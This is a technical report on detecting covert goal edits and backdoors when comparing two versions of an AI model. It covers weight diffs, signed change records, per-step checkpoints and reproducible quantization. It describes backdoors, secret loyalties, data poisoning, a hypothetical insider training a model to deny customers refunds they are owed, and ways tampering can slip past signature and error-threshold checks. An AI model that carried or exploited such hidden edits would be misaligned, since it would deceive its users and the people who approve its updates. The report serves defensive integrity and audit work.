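# Telling sanctioned updates from covert goal edits when comparing two versions of an AI model

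## Why an honest update makes a covert change hard to see

Companies that deploy AI models update them often, and each update is a chance for someone to tamper. A reviewer can check for tampering by comparing the updated model (the candidate) with a trusted copy saved earlier (the reference checkpoint). A sanctioned update is a change that someone with authority approved and recorded. A covert goal edit is an unauthorised change to what the model pursues, hidden from the people who approve updates. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat protection against such edits as a branch of information security, in which a model has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications. A difference between the two versions doesn't by itself show tampering, because a sanctioned update can alter billions of the model's numbers, and the changes made by a covert edit in the same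 release are mixed in with them.

### What an update does to a model's numbers

A language model consists of numbers called weights, arranged in matrices, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes on the results. These intermediate results, called activations, change with each input, while the weights stay the same. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. For each matrix, the weight difference, ΔW, is the candidate checkpoint's weights minus the reference checkpoint's.

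Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the formula as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the strength of the addition. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust 16.8 million values, whereas a rank-8 adapter trains only 65,536. But once an engineer merges the adapter into the model, the product BA fills the whole matrix, so a comparison of the two versions still shows changes in nearly all 16.8 million values. The change, ΔW, does keep a simple pattern, because every row is a mixture of the same eight rows.

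Full fine-tuning leaves a messier trace in the weights than training a LoRA adapter does. Biderman and colleagues, cited in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of the variance in a full update. Full fine-tuning also makes larger changes and reaches more layers. In the runs measured in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), it moved the weights about seven times as much as LoRA did, and LoRA left the embedding and output layers (which translate between text and the model's internal numbers) identical bit for bit.

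A safety patch is a small further round of training, or a direct weight change, meant to correct a known unsafe behaviour. One suitable method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Such training may change the weights only slightly. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured a released DPO stage of the open model OLMo-2-1B. The weight change, ΔW, was less than a thousandth of the size of the weights themselves, with size measured as the square root of the sum of squares. About 48% of the stored values stayed the same because the file format was too coarse to record such small changes.

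Quantization stores weights with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the block method common in files that people run on their own machines. The tool splits the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a short code, so that the weight in use is roughly the scale times the code. Four bits allow only sixteen codes, so almost every weight changes. As a rough estimate, if the weights in a block of 64 follow a bell curve, they span about 4.7 standard deviations. Sixteen codes divide that span into fifteen gaps of about 0.31 standard deviations each, and rounding to the nearest code leaves a typical error of 0.09 standard deviations (the gap divided by √12). That is 9% of the typical size of the weights, or about a hundred times the change made by the OLMo-2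 preference stage.

### The comparison with software diffs

Programmers have long reviewed updates with a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that this spares them from auditing a million lines to approve an update that changed 50. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks, using weights, activations or outputs to find and describe what changed between two versions of a model. According to *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), its main attraction is that it can reveal changes in behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic's example is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered its users to a worrying degree. Comparing it with the previous version might have caught this before release.

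Comparing two versions of a model has much the same aim as comparing two versions of a program, but weights can't be read the way code can. If a programmer changes `refund_limit = 50` to `refund_limit = 500`, a reviewer can read the line and know roughly what the program will now do. If one weight in a middle layer goes from 0.0132 to 0.0129, a reviewer can't tell from the change how the model will behave. That weight plays some part in nearly every word the model produces, and its effect depends on millions of other numbers, most of which have also changed. Banerjee and Aarne observe that security tools can flag a modification to code, but that a behaviour learned from poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

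Some methods turn the numbers into readable descriptions, but *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the earlier ones as either very resource-intensive or weak on complex fine-tunes. Anthropic's tool can list thousands of differences in a single comparison, and perhaps a small fraction of them matter for safety.

### Why size is a poor guide

A reviewer who cannot read the changes might hope to weigh them instead, and to worry more about large differences than small ones. A toy network shows why this cannot work in general. It has one input x and two hidden units, each of which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero (a function called ReLU):

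f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) − 1·ReLU(5x)

At x = 1 the output is 6 − 5 = 1. Swapping the two units only reorders the terms of the sum, so every output stays the same. But all four numbers in the weights file change. The incoming weights go from (3, 5) to (5, 3), and the outgoing weights go from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). The difference has size √26, about 5.1, against 6.2 for the original weights. If the units stay in their original order and only the −1 changes to +1, the difference has size 2, but the output at x = 1 jumps from 1 to 11.

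*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the same holds for a hidden layer of any width. With units like these, multiplying everything coming into a unit by a positive number and dividing everything going out by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. The toy case shows only that such changes are possible, since nothing about ordinary fine-tuning would usually shuffle units. But measurements on real models point the same way as the toy case.

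Shiromani compares how far an update shifts a model's next-word probabilities with how far a random change of the same size would shift them, and calls the ratio leverage. Two long stretches of pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, moved the weights by more than a third of their size but had a leverage of about 1 on ordinary prose, no more effect than random changes of that size. Released DPO stages moved the weights by only between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of their size, but had leverages from 378 to 22,570.

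A consequential update can be very small. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, which raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers act through fixed patterns spread across the model's matrices, so many stored weights change even though the update contains very little information. The result depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training the same 13 numbers on worked examples reached only 83%. Presumably the model could already do most of the maths and needed only a small change to do it reliably. This is a concern because a covert edit may also need only to redirect abilities that the model already has. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad advice makes a model behave badly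 on other subjects too, is closer to an edited goal. Work from 2025 produced it with a rank-1 adapter, the lowest rank possible, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tests how robust the effect is.

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained models to trust evidence in the prompt over memorised facts. Across ten training runs, they compared how far the weights had moved with how much that behaviour had changed. The two tended to rise together, though not significantly (a rank correlation of 0.60). Both control fine-tunes moved the weights more than either DPO run, although DPO changed the behaviour most. Ten runs are few, and a weak relation may well exist, but a reviewer who used the size of the weight change to decide which models to inspect first would have looked at both controls before either DPO model.

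### Intended effects, side effects and covert edits

A difference between two versions can be an intended effect of a sanctioned update, an unintended side effect of that update, or the result of a covert edit. Side effects cause most of the difficulty because they are real changes in behaviour that nobody expected, so nobody wrote them down.

They can also be large. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics with full fine-tuning. It improved on problems like those in the training set, but its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 0.458 to 0.222 when it reasoned at length before answering. A LoRA run on a model of the same size scored 0.467, about where it had started. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the embedding and output layers, which the adapter could not reach. That seems plausible, but the two runs also differed in length and numerical precision.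 LoRA can also do more damage than full fine-tuning, as a rank-8 adapter did on two coding tests in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026).

Quantization can also change a model's safety behaviour, which is where a reviewer would look for tampering. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. One copy became more likely to continue a harmful reply that someone had started for it. Another became less likely to go along with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The third did not change significantly. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the shifts depended on the specific pattern of rounding and not just its size. Even the gentler 8-bit rounding, which left the overall rate of harmful replies about the same, reworded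 most replies, so a reviewer comparing two versions reply by reply will find differences nearly everywhere.

Comparing two models' weights cannot show whether a change was sanctioned. If one company instructs its engineers to make a model discourage cancellations, and an employee at another company secretly trains in the same behaviour, the two weight differences could be identical. The first would still be a sanctioned update and the second a covert goal edit, because the distinction depends on who approved what, and when. Anthropic says that its own tool finds differences but does not establish whether they were deliberate or accidental.

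Liu and Tsai point out that a digital signature on a quantized file proves who published it, but not that the file is a faithful rounding of the approved weights. A dishonest publisher can validly sign a tampered file. The reviewer also needs a change record, which is a signed statement, made before review, of what the update consists of and what it should and should not alter.

### A customer-service model with three sanctioned changes

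In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service model, and its reviewer holds a reference checkpoint from before the latest release. That release contained a domain fine-tune on past support conversations, a safety patch to stop the model from revealing other customers' account details, and 4-bit quantization to cut running costs. It may also contain a covert edit, made by someone with access to the training system, that gives the model a new goal of talking customers out of refunds they are owed.

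For any one matrix, the weight difference is then a sum:

ΔW = F + P + C + E

F comes from the fine-tune, P from the patch, and C from the covert edit (zero if there is none), while E is the rounding error. The reviewer can compute the left side exactly but doesn't observe any of the terms on the right, and many different combinations of the four give the same total. The terms also aren't independent, because the engineers trained the patch on top of the fine-tuned model, and an edit made before the final rounding step also changes E. If the patch and the covert edit are each about as large as the OLMo-2 preference stage, then E is about a hundred times larger than either.

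Comparing behaviour is of limited help, because the same change can have several causes. If a reviewer notices that the candidate grants fewer refunds than the reference checkpoint, the support staff whose conversations went into the fine-tune may have been strict about refunds, the patch may have made the model wary of any request that touches an account, rounding may have shifted its refusals a little, or somebody may have edited its goals. The patch is probably the hardest of these to tell from a covert edit, because both are small, targeted changes to behaviour. Covert edits are presumably rare, so treating every such finding as tampering would mostly mean accusing honest engineers.

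### Backdoors as stand-ins for edited goals

Researchers have hardly any real covert goal edits to study, so they plant something they can measure, usually a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Backdoors suit experiments because the experimenter knows which models contain one and can activate it at will, and so can count how many a comparison catches and how many it misses. Most measurements of how well comparing versions detects tampering concern backdoors or other narrow trained behaviours, and very few concern goals.

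Backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for covert goal edits. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives the main reason. A standard backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed payload, the harmful output. A secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, can become active under varied conditions and take forms that nobody specified in advance. At the retailer, a backdoor might deny a refund whenever a message contains a certain order code. A model with an edited goal would have no such code. It might invent a deadline for one customer, push another to accept a voucher, and give a third the refund because refusing would look odd.

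It is not obvious whether a backdoor or an edited goal is easier to catch. A method that searches for one strange input with one strange response could miss an edited goal completely, but a goal that affects thousands of ordinary conversations may leave wider traces than a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears. A detection rate measured on backdoors is therefore decent evidence about edited goals only if the method does not rely on a backdoor's fixed link between trigger and payload.

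## Recording in advance what an update should change

The engineers who update a model know better than any reviewer what they did to it, so a reviewer should start by asking them which differences to expect, in order to separate those from suspicious ones. The engineers give their answer in a change record, which they sign before anyone compares the two versions. None of the standards in use today covers everything such a record needs, although medical regulators already require something close to it.

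### The fields of the record

The record begins with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The engineers list hashes for the reference checkpoint, the training data and each checkpoint they produce, so nobody can substitute another file later without causing a mismatch. For large datasets, Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a Merkle tree, which hashes each document separately and then hashes the hashes together until a single value remains. The retailer could then prove to an auditor that a particular support conversation was in the fine-tuning set without revealing the others. This would not prove that the training run used nothing else.

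The record should next include the recipe for the update. For training, the recipe includes the method, the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights), the number of passes over the data, the order of the examples and the random seed. For quantization, it includes the format, the precision of each matrix and any calibration data. Short labels are not enough. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate a 4-bit version of a small IBM Granite model from the format named on its information page, and matched only 263 of its 363 tensors (arrays of weights). The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision without mentioning it on that page. Once Liu and Tsai copied those choices, all 363 matched.

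Calibration data causes a similar problem. Some quantizers use a file of statistics, gathered by running the model over sample text, to decide which weights to round most carefully. Liu and Tsai regenerated one such file from the same text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using the new file changed 141 of 335 tensors in the quantized model. The publisher therefore has to keep the calibration file itself and record its hash.

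The record should also describe the build environment, including program versions, compiler settings and processor type. A single compiler setting that affects how the quantizer rounds a multiplication followed by an addition can change the finished file. None of the 198 popular quantized models in Liu and Tsai's census came with a full description of its build environment.

Engineers should also list the components that each step changes, which allows some strict checks. Suppose the retailer's fine-tune trained a rank-8 adapter on only the attention matrices, which the model uses to relate words to each other. Every other matrix must be bit-for-bit identical before and after that step, and the change to each attention matrix must have rank 8 or lower. Rounding the merged weights when saving them makes the rank test slightly less exact, so the engineers should keep the adapter as a separate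 file. An attacker can still pass both checks by hiding the edit inside the adapter. A rank-8 adapter may have enough capacity for this, since a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

The remaining fields concern behaviour. Each intended effect needs a named test and a numerical target. For the retailer's safety patch, the target might be that the model reveals another customer's details in fewer than 0.5% of 2,000 scripted attempts to obtain them. The engineers also list behaviours that must stay the same, within a stated tolerance. For example, the model should still grant 94% of the refunds customers are owed, give or take 2 percentage points.

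A tolerance is useful only if the test is large enough to detect differences of that size. If the reviewer gives each version a different set of 1,000 refund requests, and each version grants about 94%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000), or about 1.1 points. The 95% margin is 2.1 points either way, so the reviewer could not confirm that the true difference is within 2 points even if the measured difference were zero. With 10,000 requests per version, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points. Giving both versions the same requests usually reduces it further.

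Engineers can list only the behaviours they have thought of, and a covert edit may well affect something else. The record therefore needs a default rule that any difference outside the listed effects requires an explanation, even if it exceeds no stated tolerance.

### Why the engineers must commit first

If the engineers write their account after the reviewer has computed the weight difference, they can make it fit the result. In the sum ΔW = F + P + C + E, they can set the fine-tune's contribution F to ΔW − P − E, which leaves nothing for the covert edit C. They could do this for any weight difference, so their account would not help the reviewer rule out a covert edit.

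A change in a model's behaviour is easy to explain afterwards, even for someone who is being honest. An engineer who hears that the model now grants fewer refunds will remember that the support staff in the training conversations were often strict, but would have remembered the generous ones if refunds had gone up. Clinical researchers register a trial's main outcome before collecting data for much the same reason.

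Some fields can't be filled in before training because the resulting checkpoints don't exist yet. The engineers can sign the plan before the run starts, then add each checkpoint's hash when the step that produces it finishes, with every hash recorded before the comparison. They should give the plan's hash to the reviewer or record it in an append-only log, so that nobody can replace the plan unnoticed. If a run fails and they lower the learning rate, they add a dated amendment and leave the original plan unchanged.

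Committing early achieves little if the entries are vague. "Tone and helpfulness may vary" would excuse almost any result.

### Saving a checkpoint after each step

The retailer's engineers made three changes, and they can save the weights after each one. Call the reference checkpoint M₀, the fine-tuned model M₁, the patched model M₂ and the quantized model M₃. Once the reviewer has converted the quantized codes back into ordinary numbers, the total difference splits into three:

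M₃ − M₀ = (M₁ − M₀) + (M₂ − M₁) + (M₃ − M₂)

A reviewer who has just the first and last checkpoints can compute only the left side. A reviewer who has all four can compute each bracket and check it against that step's entry in the change record.

This helps most with small edits. Suppose, using the rough sizes from earlier, that the patch has size 1, the rounding error has size 100, and someone slipped in a covert edit of size 1 during the patch. If we ignore the fine-tune and assume that the changes point in unrelated directions, the edit increases the size of the difference in the combined comparison from √(100² + 1²) ≈ 100.005 to √(100² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 100.010. In M₂ − M₁, it increases the size from 1 to about 1.41. The reviewer still couldn't tell from size alone what the edit does, but any better method is much easier to apply when the rounding error isn't so much larger than the edit.

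Behavioural tests benefit as well. These invented results are for the retailer's model:

| Checkpoint | Owed refunds granted | Attempts that extracted another customer's details |
|---|---|---|
| M₀, reference | 94.0% | 3.1% |
| M₁, after the fine-tune | 93.6% | 3.4% |
| M₂, after the safety patch | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| M₃, after quantization | 88.4% | 0.2% |

The refund rate fell from 94.0% in M₀ to 88.4% in M₃, and nearly all of the fall came with the patch, for which the engineers had allowed 2 points. The fine-tune barely moved the rate, so strict support staff probably weren't the cause, though someone who compared only M₀ and M₃ might accept that explanation. The patch may still have caused the drop without anyone intending it, but the reviewer now knows which training run and dataset to examine.

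The recorded hash of each step's output has to match the recorded hash of the next step's input. Otherwise someone could alter M₁ undetected between the time the engineers saved it and the start of patch training. At two bytes per weight, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so two extra copies need only 28 gigabytes of storage. The additional rounds of testing probably take more resources. Separate checkpoints won't isolate an edit that someone hid in the fine-tuning data, because M₁ − M₀ then contains both F and C.

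### What signing and provenance tools record

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, published *Taming the Wild West of ML* alongside version 1.0 of its model-signing tool. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signed statement lists file paths with a hash for each, and the developers hope to add descriptive information about the model later. A user recomputes the hashes and checks that the signature comes from a trusted identity. The signature also covers a calibration file if the publisher includes one, but Liu and Tsai point out that it doesn't link that file to the quantized model made with it.

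Two other schemes describe more of a model's history. The CycloneDX machine-learning bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components. Sharif objects that it documents a model's lineage but provides no cryptographic way to verify that lineage. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a format for recording how a build process turned inputs into a released file. Liu and Tsai think its general-purpose fields could hold the calibration data and build settings, but publishers would need a version for quantized models that required those entries.

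Sharif's own proposal comes closest to a change record. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The draft links signed statements about the training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each output. The quantization statement includes the hash of the tool and the rounding error in each layer, so a verifier can reject a file with abnormally large errors. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit can change a model's answer while keeping each altered weight below the kind of threshold such a check relies on.

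Sharif's draft has two larger gaps when it comes to comparing versions. Its format for signed weights has a field for the training data but none for an earlier checkpoint, so a fine-tune or patch isn't tied to the model it started from. The draft also leaves behavioural verification out of scope, so it doesn't cover what an update should change or preserve. It is one person's proposal, not a standard, and its expiry date was 2 October 2026.

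Under any of these schemes, a valid signature shows only who released the file. To check whether the file is what the approved step produces, someone has to repeat the step or test the file some other way.

### Pre-approved changes in US and EU law

Medical regulators face a related problem because makers of AI devices want to keep retraining them after approval. A 2022 US law explicitly allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes,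 each linked to its own test.

Much of how a manufacturer handles changes to a device also applies to an AI model's change record. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and has to show that the device still meets the specifications the change wasn't meant to affect. The risk assessment covers each change alone, its interaction with the others, and their combined effect.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The retailer should do the same. If five releases in a row each reduced the share of owed refunds that were granted by 1.5 percentage points, each would pass a 2-point tolerance when compared with its predecessor, but the total drop would be 7.5 points.

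If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and drop the change, unless an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. In that case, the manufacturer may test again. This exception is reasonable, but it again allows explanations after the fact. Departing from an approved plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

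Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Public documents for 72% of those plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for. The idea is spreading, though. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of device regulators finalised its own principles for such plans in August 2026.

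Language models remain largely outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) dates the FDA's current final guidance, which is not binding, to August 2025 and reports that the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper asks how manufacturers should modify them over time but sets no requirements. The plans are also designed for manufacturers who are trying to comply, so a covert edit that did not change a device's measured accuracy could meet every acceptance criterion.

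The EU AI Act has a similar effect because it defines when a changed system needs a new assessment. A high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or credit scoring, must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market and another after any "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

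For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers carry out the assessment themselves, whereas the FDA reviews every plan before authorising it. A covert goal edit would presumably count as a substantial modification, but someone would have to detect it first. The retailer's customer-service model would probably not be high-risk. The Act originally scheduled most of its high-risk rules to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later.

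### If an insider writes the record

The person who fills in the change record may also be the one best placed to plant a covert edit. Liu and Tsai acknowledge this limit in their own scheme, in which whoever quantizes the model signs a list of the inputs. That person usually supplies several of the inputs, including the calibration file, and the signed list identifies the file but doesn't establish that it was harmless. An attacker can also prepare full-precision weights that produce malicious behavior only after rounding. The resulting model is then malicious even if the person quantizing it acts honestly and records the step accurately.

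An insider at the retailer could leave the edit out of the record. The record might list 40,000 support conversations when the training run also used 300 invented ones that teach the model to talk customers out of refunds. A reviewer can test this specific false claim by checking whether the recorded data and recipe produce the recorded checkpoint.

An insider is harder to catch if they include the 300 conversations in the dataset and give the purpose as "fewer mistaken refunds". The hashes match and repeating the training gives the same model, so someone has to read the data and notice what those conversations teach. That may be feasible with 40,000 conversations, but not with a pretraining corpus. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of any size. That would be 0.0017% of the draft's example corpus of 15 million documents. The draft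 includes a field for the results of screening for poisoned data, but the issuer fills it in.

Dividing the work makes both kinds of deception harder. Someone outside the training team should write the list of behaviours that must stay the same, and keep it from one release to the next, so that an insider can't widen the refund tolerance to 10 points just before a release where it matters. Sharif warns that a thief with the provider's main signing key could forge the entire chain, and recommends keeping the key in secure hardware and requiring several people to take part in key ceremonies. An insider who still gets a false record past these controls has committed to particular files and settings before the review, so other people can try to reproduce each step. Quantization is the easiest step to start with, because with the right settings they can often recreate the file exactly.

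## Repeating the quantization and comparing the files

A reviewer who has the patched model M₂, the recipe and the calibration file can quantize M₂ again and compare the result with M₃, the file that the engineers want to release. If the two match bit for bit, M₃ is exactly what the recorded inputs produce, and the reviewer has accounted for all the rounding error, which can be a hundred times larger than a safety patch. The reviewer can then look for a covert edit by comparing M₀, M₁ and M₂, which don't contain that error.

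### Codes, scales and rounding steps

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the formats available in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. One of the simpler 4-bit formats groups weights into blocks of 32 and stores each weight as a code, a whole number from −8 to 7. The program multiplies the code by the block's scale to restore the weight.

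Four weights are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the quantizer sets the scale to 0.007, so that the largest weight gets code 7. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number:

| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.007 | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.049 | 0 |
| −0.020 | −2.86 | −3 | −0.021 | −0.001 |
| 0.011 | 1.57 | 2 | 0.014 | +0.003 |
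| −0.033 | −4.71 | −5 | −0.035 | −0.002 |

Neighbouring restored values differ by one rounding step, which equals the scale. Changing the third code from 2 to 3 moves that weight from 0.014 to 0.021, the smallest move possible without changing the scale. Changing the scale moves every nonzero weight in the block slightly.

Matching the largest weight to the largest code isn't always the best choice. In a post about quantizing its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, NVIDIA explains that one very large weight can make the scale so large that smaller weights round to zero. The more elaborate llama.cpp formats therefore search for the scale with the smallest total squared error. In the example, a scale of 0.0068 gives the same four codes but restores the weights as 0.0476, −0.0204, 0.0136 and −0.0340. The total squared error is then 9.9 millionths, compared with 14 millionths for 0.007, so 0.0068 is the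 better scale by this measure.

A calibration file can reverse that choice. If it makes the first weight ten times as important as the others, the totals become 27.5 millionths for 0.0068 and 14 millionths for 0.007, and the search keeps 0.007. The finished file therefore depends on the calibration data, and it can also depend on very small differences in how a computer does the sums.

### What a match or a mismatch establishes

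Liu and Tsai treat quantization as a function T:

quantized file = T(source weights, recipe, calibration file, non-weight parts, build environment)

The non-weight parts include the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, and the template that formats conversations. If these five inputs allow only one output, anyone who has them can run T and compare hashes. A file that T produced from these inputs always matches, so the test gives no false alarms as long as the record is complete. A file with a single altered code fails, even if the reviewer doesn't know what kind of alteration to look for.

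A mismatch shows a departure from the record, though not necessarily a malicious one. Liu and Tsai could not at first recreate one Granite model because its publisher, though honest, hadn't mentioned some precision settings. A reviewer should first ask the engineers for missing details, and should worry if none of the settings they supply reproduces the file.

Software developers already do something similar. Liu and Tsai report that independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system. Many of the differences developers had to remove were incidental, such as timestamps and file paths, which a tool can strip out before the comparison. The differences Liu and Tsai found with quantized models were in the weights themselves, so stripping doesn't help. The engineers have to record the build environment or choose settings that make it irrelevant.

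Liu and Tsai propose having independent rebuilders repeat the quantization from the signed list of inputs and post their results to a public log. Not every user then has to repeat the work, because one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file.

### Why nobody can do this for most popular models

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of llama.cpp-format models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two contained no suitable weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. To pass, a repository had to disclose the source weights, the quantizer version, any calibration file and the build environment, and none of the 198 did.

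The GGUF file format has no field for the build environment, so checking the files' metadata was bound to fail. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the publishers' information pages. Nineteen pages listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the target processor or the compiler setting that turned out to matter.

The other inputs are easier to find. For 148 of the 198 repositories, the source weights and any calibration file appeared to be public. That total is generous because the parent model's weights count as source weights for a fine-tuned model. It falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain the source weights.

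A verifier can also guess the environment and accept a match if one turns up. This works for at least three of the 198 files, but nobody has measured what share of popular models someone could reproduce. The retailer has an advantage over these outsiders because its engineers can record the environment as they use it.

### Why two compilers give different files

The same quantizer on the same machine gives the same file every time. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of machine, build and format ten times each and never saw a hash change. But when they compiled the quantizer for arm64 and x86 processors and quantized identical weights on both, the files differed in three of the four formats.

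Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a result can depend on when they round. To work out a × b + c, one program may round the product before adding c, whereas another uses a fused instruction that rounds only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 if the program first rounds the product to 5.61, and to 0.0088 if it doesn't. Suppose this is the error for one candidate scale, and a rival scale has an error of 0.0095. Only the program that rounds the product first will choose the rival.

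Real quantizers keep about seven digits, so their outputs differ only when two scales are nearly tied, but this happens often enough to matter in a model with millions of blocks. Liu and Tsai tried three model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and the share of bytes that differed grew with model size.

In the main tests, the arm64 compiler fused these operations by default, but the x86 compiler did not. Compiling with `-ffp-contract=off` prevents the fusing, and all four formats then matched across the two machines. For the one model measured, perplexity (a text-prediction score where lower is better) was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference within the noise.

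A llama.cpp contributor had already reported the cause and proposed making the setting standard, but the proposal was still awaiting approval in September 2026. ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) announced a major new version that November. A reviewer should check the setting in whichever version the engineers used.

### Recreating eight published files

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of four Qwen models. All eight files came from one publisher, who shares more than most: the source weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. With only the format named on the information page, Liu and Tsai could recreate one file of the eight. They then copied the publisher's recipe, meaning the precision of each tensor. On an x86 machine, the numbers of matching tensors were:

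| Model and version | Format name only | With the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 |
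| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 of 339 | 339 of 339 |

The x86 compiler had the right setting by default, so Liu and Tsai only needed the correct recipe there. On the arm64 machine, they also had to change the compiler setting. With the correct recipe but the default setting, the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-0.8B matched in only 193 of 335 tensors. All 335 matched once fusing was turned off.

Two of the 8-bit files still did not match on arm64, each because of one tensor that contained blocks of all-zero weights. The two processors produced different codes for those blocks. The restored weights were zero either way, so the difference changed the hash but did not affect the model. In total, five files matched on arm64 and seven on x86.

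The remaining failure, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B, came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapts the quantizer to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations and matched at most 170 of the file's 339 tensors. They never found the publisher's environment, and for many older files the original environment may be lost.

Liu and Tsai took the quantization recipe from the published file's header, which lists the precision of each tensor. That is a sensible way to find out why two files differ, but a reviewer who suspects tampering should take the recipe from the change record. Otherwise, the reviewer would be checking the suspect file partly against itself.

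The same publisher released Qwen3.5-0.8B in 23 formats. Liu and Tsai could recreate all 23 with the recipe, but none from the format name alone. NVIDIA's "4-bit" version of Nemotron 3 Ultra keeps its attention layers at 16 bits and some other layers at 8.

For one further model, Liu and Tsai also repeated the step before quantization, in which the publisher converts the developer's original checkpoint into the source file, and their result matched bit for bit. This is only one case, but the check can evidently extend back to the weights the developer released.

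### Why the calibration file has to come from the engineers

Recomputing the calibration file would be safer for the reviewer than accepting the engineers' copy. Liu and Tsai tried this and failed, even though they used the same release of llama.cpp and every count of processed tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) matched. The importance values typically differed by about 0.0055%. Turning off fusing did not help, and the results from the arm64 and x86 machines also differed from each other.

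The values probably differ because each is a sum over thousands of tokens, and processors that add the numbers in a different order round them differently. A discrepancy of 0.0055% has no practical importance in itself, but it can change which scale the search chooses when two are nearly tied. This is why the recomputed file led to a different quantized model.

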